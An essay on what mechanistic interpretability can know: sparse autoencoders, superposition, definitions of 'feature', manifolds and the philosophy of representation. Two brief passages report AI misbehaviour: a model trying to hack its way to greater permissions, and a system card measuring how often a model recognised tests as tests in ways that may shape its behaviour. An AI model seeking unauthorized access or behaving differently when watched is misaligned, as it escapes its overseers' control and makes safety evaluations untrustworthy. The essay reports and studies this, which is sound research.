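# Features, Natural Kinds and Just-So Stories: What Interpretability Research Can Know

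## How researchers look inside a neural network

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic operations, governed by numbers called weights or parameters. An automatic training process adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the network does well on its training examples. Developers write the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the trained network ends up following, and they usually do not know them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of this research that tries to work out those rules from the network's internal numbers.

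In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the job into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and test the descriptions. For the first step, they borrow an old philosophical phrase and ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". The phrase implies that a network has parts of its own, which a good method would uncover. Researchers disagree about whether networks have such parts or only more and less useful ways of being divided up. The disagreement is hard to follow without some knowledge of their tools.

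### Activations and neurons

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers. Within a layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule, the ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A layer of three neurons might produce the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as three parts of the first to four parts of the second. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons. Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, also keep a running list of numbers called the residual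 stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Researchers treat its contents as activations too.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of this line of research, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs (*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, 2022). Someone who reverse-engineers software has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables, without the variable names. The analogy is a good guide to the work, except that nobody put variables into the network the way a programmer puts them into a program.

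Neural networks are in one respect easier to study than brains. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

### Why single neurons disappointed

Neurons are the obvious candidates for the parts of a neural network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons and takes most of its examples from an image classifier called InceptionV1. Some neurons proved understandable, including a family that responds to curved edges, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. The team drew artificial curves and found that the neurons responded only near the expected angle. They also rotated photographs that activated one neuron, and found that it stopped responding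 as the next neuron in the family started.

Other neurons were harder to make sense of. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the team found no subtle property that the three share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Language models have many polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

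*Zoom In* also suggested that networks mix unrelated features in one neuron to save neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two don't appear together. This is an example of superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

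In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built tiny networks to see whether training would produce such an arrangement. In one experiment, the "features" were five numbers in an artificial input, some more important than others, and the network had to compress them into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

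Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with the value 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) along each neighbour, and of about −0.81 along the other two directions. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small downward offset can remove the false readings of 0.31. The errors become serious only when several features are present at once, which seldom happens if each is rare. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

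If large networks do the same, they must have polysemantic neurons, because they represent more features than they have neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four features, A to D, which are equally common, never occur together, and each call for a different next token. If the neuron is active only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, and so the neuron with two meanings, even though no superposition is involved. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy results would carry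 over to real networks. Four years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that don't match any single neuron, researchers need a way to find those directions. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild each of the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction.

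We can pass the same activation, (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), to an SAE with four latents, one more than the activation has numbers. The SAE's first part, the *encoder*, computes a weighted sum of the three numbers for each latent, adds an offset and applies a ReLU. If the fourth latent's weights are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its offset is zero, its value is 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. If the first latent has weights (1, −0.75, 0) and the same offset, its value is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. If the second latent's value is also 0 and the third's is 0.5, the result is the *sparse code* (0, 0, 0.5, 2). In a real SAE, the code may have tens of thousands of entries, all but a few dozen of them zero.

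The *decoder* then multiplies each latent's direction by that latent's entry in the code and adds the results. If the four directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), then half of the third plus twice the fourth gives (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), a perfect copy of the original vector.

Training adjusts encoder and decoder together so as to make a *loss* small. With *h* for the activation, *ĥ* for the copy and *z* for the code, the standard loss is

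$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty on the size of the code, multiplied by a weight, λ, that the researcher sets. Three possible codes for the same activation illustrate the trade-off between the two terms.

| Code | Copy | Squared error | Sum of code | Loss, λ = 0.1 | Loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0.5, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) | 0 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 3.30 |
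| (0, 0, 0.5, 2) | (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) | 0 | 2.5 | **0.25** | 2.50 |
| (0, 0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.45 | **2.25** |

The first code repeats the neurons. The second copies the activation equally well with a smaller sum, so its penalty is lower. But when λ is 1, the third code has the lowest total loss, and it uses only one of the two latents. The number of latents an activation "contains" therefore depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries, where the researcher chooses *k*.

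Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a 512-neuron layer, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They kept the encoder simple because they were concerned that a stronger algorithm might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot use. The loss does not measure what a latent means or whether the network's output depends on it, so both need separate evidence. For example, a latent could reflect a regularity in the training text that plays no part in the network's computation.

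### Giving a latent its label

After training, a latent is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers run the network on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the latent, usually focusing on those that activate it most strongly. They can read the passages themselves, but not for millions of latents.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to automate the interpretation of neurons in an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of the neuron's behavior. Then, given only the explanation, it predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the neuron's actual responses. The project covered all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

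In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to SAEs for about $200 per million latents. One of their latents fires on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The labelling model described it as marking movement or change, often a return or reversal. A second model then receives the label and a mixture of passages, and either picks out the passages on which the latent fires or judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which it fires. A good label lets the second model sort the passages correctly.

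A latent's label depends on which passages it is written from. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples alone are precise but miss much of what the latent does, while labels written from the whole range of activations can be too vague to mean anything. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* features a latent for Arabic script. When its value is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 25% when it is barely active. Someone who read only the top passages would think the latent more specific to Arabic than it is. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that such choices also affect the scores, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident neuron labels.

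### Probes, interventions and circuits

Researchers use a probe to look for a property they have already named. They gather inputs with and without the property, record the activations, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If an activation consists of three numbers, the probe may be just three weights and a cut-off. Probing doesn't change the activations, so a successful probe shows that they contain information about the property, but not whether the network uses it.

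Interventions address that second point by changing an activation and watching the output. *Ablation* removes a part. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. *Steering* pushes an activation along a direction. The same team held the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers one to ten, and the model switched to Arabic. *Patching* swaps in an activation from another input. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of Italy is" while copying in an activation from "The capital of France is". If the answer becomes Paris, the copied activation carried the information the model was using to identify the country.

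Intervening on a latent can show that the natural reading of its label is wrong. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts how the AI developer Anthropic investigated cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack its way to greater permissions. Latents for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time and seemed to be causing the behavior. But suppressing them made the model more aggressive, so they had apparently been contributing to its restraint.

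A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, thought to carry out a particular behaviour. The curve neurons of InceptionV1 are the classic example. Each takes most of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, with positive weights from detectors at a similar angle and negative weights from detectors at an opposing angle. Olah and colleagues found this pattern by examining the weights, then set new weights by hand to follow it, and the hand-built circuit behaved much like the original. In language models, some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour over many prompts, and others trace how latents feed into one another on a single prompt.

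### From *Zoom In* to safety assessments

The curve circuit was meant to promote a larger research programme, which *Zoom In* set out in 2020 as three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

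The team called these claims "deliberately speculative". They compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong, and they admitted that the evidence for their own last claim was "anecdotal". They meant the claims both as statements about what networks are like and as advice on useful ways to understand them. Much of the later argument comes from people who accept the claims in one of these senses and doubt them in the other.

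Developers now cite findings of this kind when they judge whether a model is safe. In November 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card does little to estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

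The 43% is a count of internal states, and a person or a model first had to decide what those states were. The figure's value depends on what a feature is, which researchers define in several conflicting ways, and on whether the features were in the network before anyone applied the tools. Two SAEs trained on the same network can return different latents, and Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". If the reading was mistaken, and the model was not treating the test as a test, what result would have shown it?

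## What "feature" means

The Arabic latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* is a feature on almost any definition of the word. People can name the property it responds to, it has a direction in activation space, an SAE returned it, and the model predicts Arabic less well without it. Harder cases meet some definitions but not others. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that different papers use the same word for different quantities, which makes their results hard to compare.

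### Five definitions and where they break

The most familiar definition of a feature is a property of the input that people can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), for example, describes features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. Elhage and colleagues considered this definition but noted that AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. By this definition, the structure would become a feature only when somebody understood it, even though nothing in AlphaFold had changed. Such a case is plausible. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that chess grandmasters have improved by learning concepts that researchers extracted from a model. They also think that interpretability may need new words for some of what it finds.

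At the other extreme, any function of the input could count as a feature. Then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Elhage and colleagues thought this was inadequate because cats and cars seem basic, while their sum seems to be a mixture. They wanted a definition that includes the unknown chemical structure but excludes mixtures. Their working definition of a feature was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors turn up in vision models above a certain size. The chemical structure would qualify too if large enough protein models devoted a neuron to it.

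Elhage and colleagues called this definition "slightly circular" and raised a further difficulty in a footnote. Any given feature should get its own neuron at some network size, but a network of any size may keep a large share of its features in superposition. The definition therefore gives little help with features that researchers have found only in superposition, which is the common case. It also depends on what a larger model would do, and that model might devote a neuron to some property that the model under study ignores. They weren't attached to the definition and thought it a mistake to settle on any definition too early.

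Olah's comparison of a network with a compiled program suggests a more mechanical definition, in which a feature is a primitive of the network's algorithm, one of the variables its computation actually uses. Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a model that recognises circles, triangles and squares in red, blue and green. If the model handles colour and shape separately, it has six features, but an SAE with many latents may return nine, one for each combination. Source code would settle the matter for a program that somebody wrote, but a trained network has none, and it may not have a single clean algorithm either. It might handle colour and shape separately for most objects and memorise a few odd combinations, in which case it would have neither six nor nine primitives.

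Other researchers define features by their geometry. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines them as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. Joshi and colleagues don't require a concept. They call any subspace (a line, a plane or a flat region of more dimensions) a feature, and leave whether it means anything to further evidence. This avoids the problems of both the unnamed structure and the missing algorithm, but it makes features too easy to find. Even an activation of three numbers has infinitely many directions, and all of them count as features. Nobody can be wrong in saying that a network has such a feature, because they are claiming nothing about what the network does.

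The narrowest definition is the easiest to apply. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" for a unit of the SAE itself. Researchers can count these units, but the count depends on the dictionary size and sparsity penalty they chose. The definition also includes latents that the network never uses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because words describe it well. A stricter definition could exclude unused latents by requiring a feature both to stand for a concept and to affect the network's output, but the word "concept" brings back the problem with AlphaFold.

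Researchers can define "feature" as they like, as long as their evidence fits the definition. An SAE that returns a million latents with good labels gives people a million describable ways to sort text, but this doesn't show that the network computes with a million variables.

### Are features directions?

Much of this work relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions that add together. Shi and colleagues write it as

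$$h(x)\approx\sum_j \rho_j(x)\,w_j$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation for an input *x*, *ρ*ⱼ(*x*) measures how much of property *j* the input has, and *w*ⱼ is the direction for that property. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. If you take the list for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the result is close to the list for "queen".

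Elhage and colleagues expected such arrangements because most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and because a neuron can pick out a property in a single step if the property lies along a direction. But they added that whether a representation is linear depends on which properties count as features. Suppose a network gives each of the nine coloured shapes its own direction, all at right angles. The formula holds if the features are the nine combinations, but fails if they are the three colours and three shapes, because no choice of directions for "red", "triangle" and the rest adds up to the right nine. So researchers have to say which properties the hypothesis is about before they can test it.

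Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. The *weak* version holds that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, and the *strong* version holds that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Much SAE research also assumes that each direction stands for one thing that a person can understand on its own. The strong version and this assumption together make up the "strong feature hypothesis", which implies that a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe everything the network does.

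The difference matters most to someone who wants to show that a model *lacks* something. A researcher needs only the weak hypothesis to find a direction for deception, but needs a complete catalogue of features to conclude from it that the model has no way to deceive. Elhage and colleagues had suggested listing all of a model's features as a way to get this kind of assurance. Smith wasn't sure that anybody held the strong hypothesis outright, but he thought such plans depended on it.

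Smith considered the weak version well supported but had several reasons to doubt the strong one. One was that nobody can say what makes a concept simple. "Dog" might be simple, or it might be a compound of breeds, or "dog" and "greyhound" might both be simple. A wider SAE can make finer divisions, and a wide enough one could give every training example its own latent. This reminded Smith of Funes, a Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

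Computations also need internal bookkeeping. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count that corresponds to nothing in its input or output. Someone who labels latents by reading the passages that activate them would struggle to recognise such a counter, because it makes sense only as part of the procedure. The counter could still be represented as a direction, so it is a problem for the assumption about meaning but not for the strong linear hypothesis.

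Meaning may also shift with context. In small language models, Smith found latents that seemed to signal to a circuit whether a noun was singular or plural. But the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested that many did something more specific. He concluded that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which can vary with context.

His deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can represent things *tacitly*. A chess player may well have an inner picture of the board, but something still has to choose a move on it, and if that took another inner picture, the explanation would never end. At some point a system must behave correctly without consulting a stored statement of what it is doing. A network could follow the rule for how knights move through many small tendencies spread over its weights, with no direction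 for the rule, so even a complete list of its directions would leave the rule out.

The comments under the essay were mostly sympathetic, and several discussed how to test its ideas. One reader doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a network that doesn't use directions from one that uses directions people can't understand. The reader had also tested steering on many concepts and found that many steered badly, which is weak evidence that some concepts have no direction. Smith agreed that a clean test would be hard to design. He added that the stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a fixed set of true features that a wide or well-tuned SAE should converge on, and that he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

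Another commenter offered a reason to expect directions. When a network has to make a decision based on a property, a boundary in activation space separates the two outcomes, and some direction is perpendicular to that boundary. If the network also has to combine the property with others in the same layer, keeping them in separate subspaces helps. Where no decision is needed, the property may spread over several dimensions. Smith thought the question was empirical, and that the best argument for directions was the number of robust examples people had found.

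A third commenter compared features with the "holes" of semiconductor physics. Engineers treat a missing electron as a particle because this makes the material's behaviour easier to describe. This is a pragmatist's defence, since it requires only that directions be a convenient description. Smith preferred the comparison with philosophy of mind, which also deals with how something inside a system stands for a concept. The replies give reasons to expect many directions, but no reason to expect only directions, and the strong hypothesis requires both.

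### Two features in one number

Someone who accepts the weak hypothesis still needs a way to tell whether a given feature is present. Shi and colleagues give an example that can be worked by hand. Each of two features is independently present (1) with probability *p* and absent (0) otherwise. The network has only one number to store both, and it stores the first minus the second. A *decoder* then has to recover the features from that number.

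A ReLU decoder takes the stored number as its reading of feature 1 and the negative of that number as its reading of feature 2, and replaces anything below zero with zero. A linear decoder may only multiply the number by one constant and add another. Its best reading of feature 1 turns out to be *p* plus half the stored number. With *p* = 0.01, the four possible cases look like this:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | How often | Stored number | ReLU reading of feature 1 | Best linear reading of feature 1 |
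|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU decoder goes wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability *p*². Shi and colleagues score decoders by *R*², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. It equals one minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance, *p*(1 − *p*). For the ReLU decoder this gives

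$$R^2=1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)}=1-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The score is 0.89 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.99 when *p* is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features get rarer. The best linear decoder scores exactly ½, whatever *p* is. Half the variation in the stored number comes from the other feature, and a linear decoder has no way to filter it out. (If the features are common, with *p* above ⅓, the linear decoder is the better of the two.)

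A researcher who permits only linear decoders will find feature 1 half missing, but a neuron in the next layer can recover it almost perfectly because it applies a ReLU. In the table, even the linear reading gives the same yes-or-no answers as the ReLU if the cut-off is 0.25. A low score from a linear decoder therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent. Anyone who says that a feature is present should say which decoders they permit and how much error they allow.

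The stored number is zero when both features are present and also when neither is, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart. In other cases, a very powerful decoder may find more information than the network itself can use.

### Six levels of claim

Recovering a feature's value is only one thing researchers might claim to have done. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, which need different evidence. The last column of the table applies these levels to the Arabic latent.

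| Level | The claim | For Arabic script |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation carries statistical information about the feature, so some decoder beats a guess made without it | The activation helps to tell Arabic text from other text |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to within a stated error | A linear decoder, say, recovers it with an *R*² of at least 0.95 |
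| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and scale | The latent's direction is the network's direction for Arabic, and not a neighbour or a mixture |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the activation | The model still handles Arabic when it runs on the SAE's copy |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Steering produces Arabic by the route that the researchers describe |
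| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts counterfactuals that played no part in fitting it | Researchers correctly predict the effects of new changes inside the model |

Bricken and colleagues' ablation and steering experiments with this latent support level 1 and much of level 5. They don't settle level 3, because a nearby direction might have had the same effects.

A claim at one level doesn't necessarily imply the claims at lower or higher levels. A decoder can recover the values of features even when the data don't determine a unique set of directions, so level 2 can hold without level 3. Level 4 can also hold without level 6, because a substitute can preserve a network's outputs while computing them differently.

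The evidence needed to show that a feature exists depends on how "feature" is defined. If a feature is whatever an SAE returns, training the SAE is enough. If a feature is a primitive of the network's algorithm, reporting one is a claim at level 6, and a label that predicts where a latent fires is far from enough evidence for it.

### Rings and surfaces

A structure that a network clearly uses and that doesn't break down into independent directions would count against the strong hypothesis. The best-known candidate comes from Engels and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

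If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). To get from Monday to Tuesday you add (−0.38, 0.78), but to get from Thursday to Friday you add (0, −0.87), so no single direction means "one day later". The halfway point between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre of the circle and doesn't correspond to any day.

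The ring lies in a plane spanned by two directions, so a defender of directions can call the two coordinates the features. The plane is itself a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition. Neither description specifies the ring, because the plane includes the empty middle as well as the days, and the order of the week appears only in how the two coordinates vary together.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose that such shapes should be the units of interpretability. They call them manifolds, by which they mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. In their model, which they call an *additive mixture of manifolds*, an activation is a sum of points, each from a different manifold:

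$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

*S* is the small set of manifolds in use for this input, *m*ᵢ is a position on manifold *i*, and *f*ᵢ maps that position into activation space. For a sentence about a cold Thursday, one term might give the position on the ring of days and another the position on a curve of temperatures. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray from the origin.

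To look for manifolds, the team wrote sentence templates for concepts such as days, ages, colours and temperatures, filled in different values, and recorded the activations at layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for days formed a cycle. Those for colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as a further dimension. Nearby points had similar meanings.

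Shapes like these are weaker evidence than they look. If one quantity varies and the rest of the sentence stays fixed, the activations of almost any network that responds smoothly will form a curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also intervened on the activations. They averaged the activations for each value of a concept, then moved the model's activation gradually from one average to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly along the way, so position on the shape affects the output. The example of the days is less informative about the curve itself, because a straight line between neighbouring days stays close to the circle, with its midpoint still at 90% of the radius.

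The same team tested how SAEs represent manifolds. Ideally, a few latents would span the space that contains the whole manifold, and the same few would fire for every point on it. In Llama, the five kinds of SAE they trained instead spread each manifold over many overlapping latents, most of which covered only part of it. On the manifold of years, typical latents fired on years with the same final digit, and others tracked the decade. Someone who read the labels of these latents one by one would never learn that they belong to a single structure. Many different sets of latents can cover the same manifold, which may be one reason repeated SAE runs produce different latents.

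Finding a manifold requires regrouping the latents it was split into, and the methods for doing this rest on assumptions. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions, assuming that latents from the same manifold do. Bhalla and colleagues object that latents covering neighbouring stretches of a manifold need not point in similar directions. They instead grouped latents by whether they tend to fire together or exclude one another. In a small test with days, colours and temperatures, this method separated the three concepts, while grouping by direction did not. It also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

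They model networks as additive mixtures of manifolds because this allows exact results, and they don't assert that networks really are such mixtures. They also treat the strict geometrical definition of a manifold as a working assumption, and describe their use of the word as partly convention and "partly hope".

### Parts of the weights

Directions and manifolds are both ways to divide up activations, which the network computes using its weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for their units in the weights instead.

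Their method splits each weight matrix, the grid of weights that one step of a layer applies, into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads the activation along one direction and writes the result along another. If a piece reads along (0.6, 0.8, 0), then the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) gives a reading of 2, and the piece writes twice its output direction. Training pushes the pieces towards four properties:

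- Together they add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible matter for any one input.
- Those that don't matter can be removed in any combination without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third property is the most demanding. If two pieces cancel each other out, so that removing both does no harm but removing either one does, the method has to treat both as important. The same rule discourages pieces that are too narrow. Training keeps switching some of the supposedly unimportant pieces back on, partly at random and partly in whatever combination does the most damage. If the method replaced one broad piece with fifty specialised ones and used only one at a time, the other forty-nine would then ruin the output.

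Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces in all and about 205 for a typical token. When they raised the maximum number of pieces up to eightfold, the number in use hardly changed. In *transcoders* (relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer computes), the number of dictionary entries in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. This is some evidence that the number of pieces depends on the network rather than on the maximum allowed, at least if one accepts the method's other requirements.

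Many of the pieces are easy to label. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Others, like Smith's loop counter, have a function but no subject matter. One piece helps the model attend to recent tokens, and when the team removed it, that attention fell sharply. Because this piece matters on 96.7% of tokens, nobody could have worked out its role by reading the passages that activate it.

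The pieces account for less of the model than these examples suggest. With all of them switched on, the reassembled model predicts text about as well as the original did after 82% of its training. With only the pieces that the method marks as important for each token, it does about as well as the original did after 12%. The third property also holds only up to a point. A short search for harmful combinations of "unimportant" pieces finds some that moderately damage the output, and a search eight times as long finds some that ruin it.

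The method also assumes that networks are modular, meaning that different parts are active on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody could decompose a network into separate functional units if this were false. They also assume that a piece which reads one direction and writes another is a suitable basic unit. Some of their pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. This is the same arrangement that stored two features in one number. They think components with all four properties would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires first accepting the philosophical claim that networks outside the toy cases have such mechanisms.

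## What makes an internal state a representation

The word "feature" causes trouble partly because researchers use it for both properties of the input and parts of the network. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). *Zoom In* says that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network. But the same article describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and the heads are in the photographs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but they also apply it to curve detectors, which are part of the network.

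Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what that state represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. If we ask whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy things, we are asking about content. The linear representation hypothesis is about vehicles, since it is one answer to whether the model represents something with a neuron, a direction or a manifold.

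A reader of Williams's essay thought this confusion fairly harmless and worried more about a subtler one, between features researchers find by their local statistics and features they find by their effect on the whole computation. An SAE works from the statistics of activations, so its latents are candidate vehicles, and people supply the contents by writing labels. Philosophers have debated for decades what would make such a label true, mostly with animals in mind.

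### What the frog's neuron stands for

A frog will snap its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past it, usually a fly but sometimes a pellet that somebody has thrown. Suppose one neuron fires just before every snap. It might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. Firing at the pellet was an error if the neuron represents flies, but not if it represents small dark moving things. More recordings won't settle which of these it represents, because everybody already agrees about when it fires.

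The Arabic latent raises the same problem, since most of the tokens that barely activate it aren't Arabic. Its activations on those non-Arabic tokens could be errors by a latent for Arabic script, or correct responses by a latent for something broader.

The simplest theory holds that a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures such information as

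$$I(X,Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

*H*(*X*) is the average surprise in learning the value of *X*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows *Y*. Suppose that out of every 100 moments, the frog meets a fly in 20, a pellet in 5 and nothing in 75, and that the neuron fires in all 25 moments when something moves. Its firing then carries the following information about three candidate contents.

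| Candidate content | Information (bits) | Firings that would be errors |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | 0.81 | 0 of 25 |
| Fly or pellet | 0.81 | 0 of 25 |
| Fly | 0.54 | 5 of 25 |

"Fly" covaries least well with the state. A state covaries best with the full range of things that trigger it, including those that supposedly trigger it by mistake, so a theory that uses only covariation can't count any of them as mistakes. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse in bad light that triggers the state dogs normally trigger. The correlations don't determine whether the state's content is "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light". The state also covaries with the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina, so covariation doesn't rule those out as its content either.

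Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual states carry as much information as before, but they reach left for things on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, but we can't justify this by the amount of information it carries.

Fred Dretske based his theory of representation on information, but he thought information alone was not enough. He proposed that a state becomes a representation during a period of learning, in which it acquires the function of indicating something. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that a system must already have the right organisation before a state in it can acquire this function. Whether or not this objection succeeds, Dretske's proposal makes representation depend on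 what a state is for, as well as on what it correlates with.

### Functions, maps and glosses

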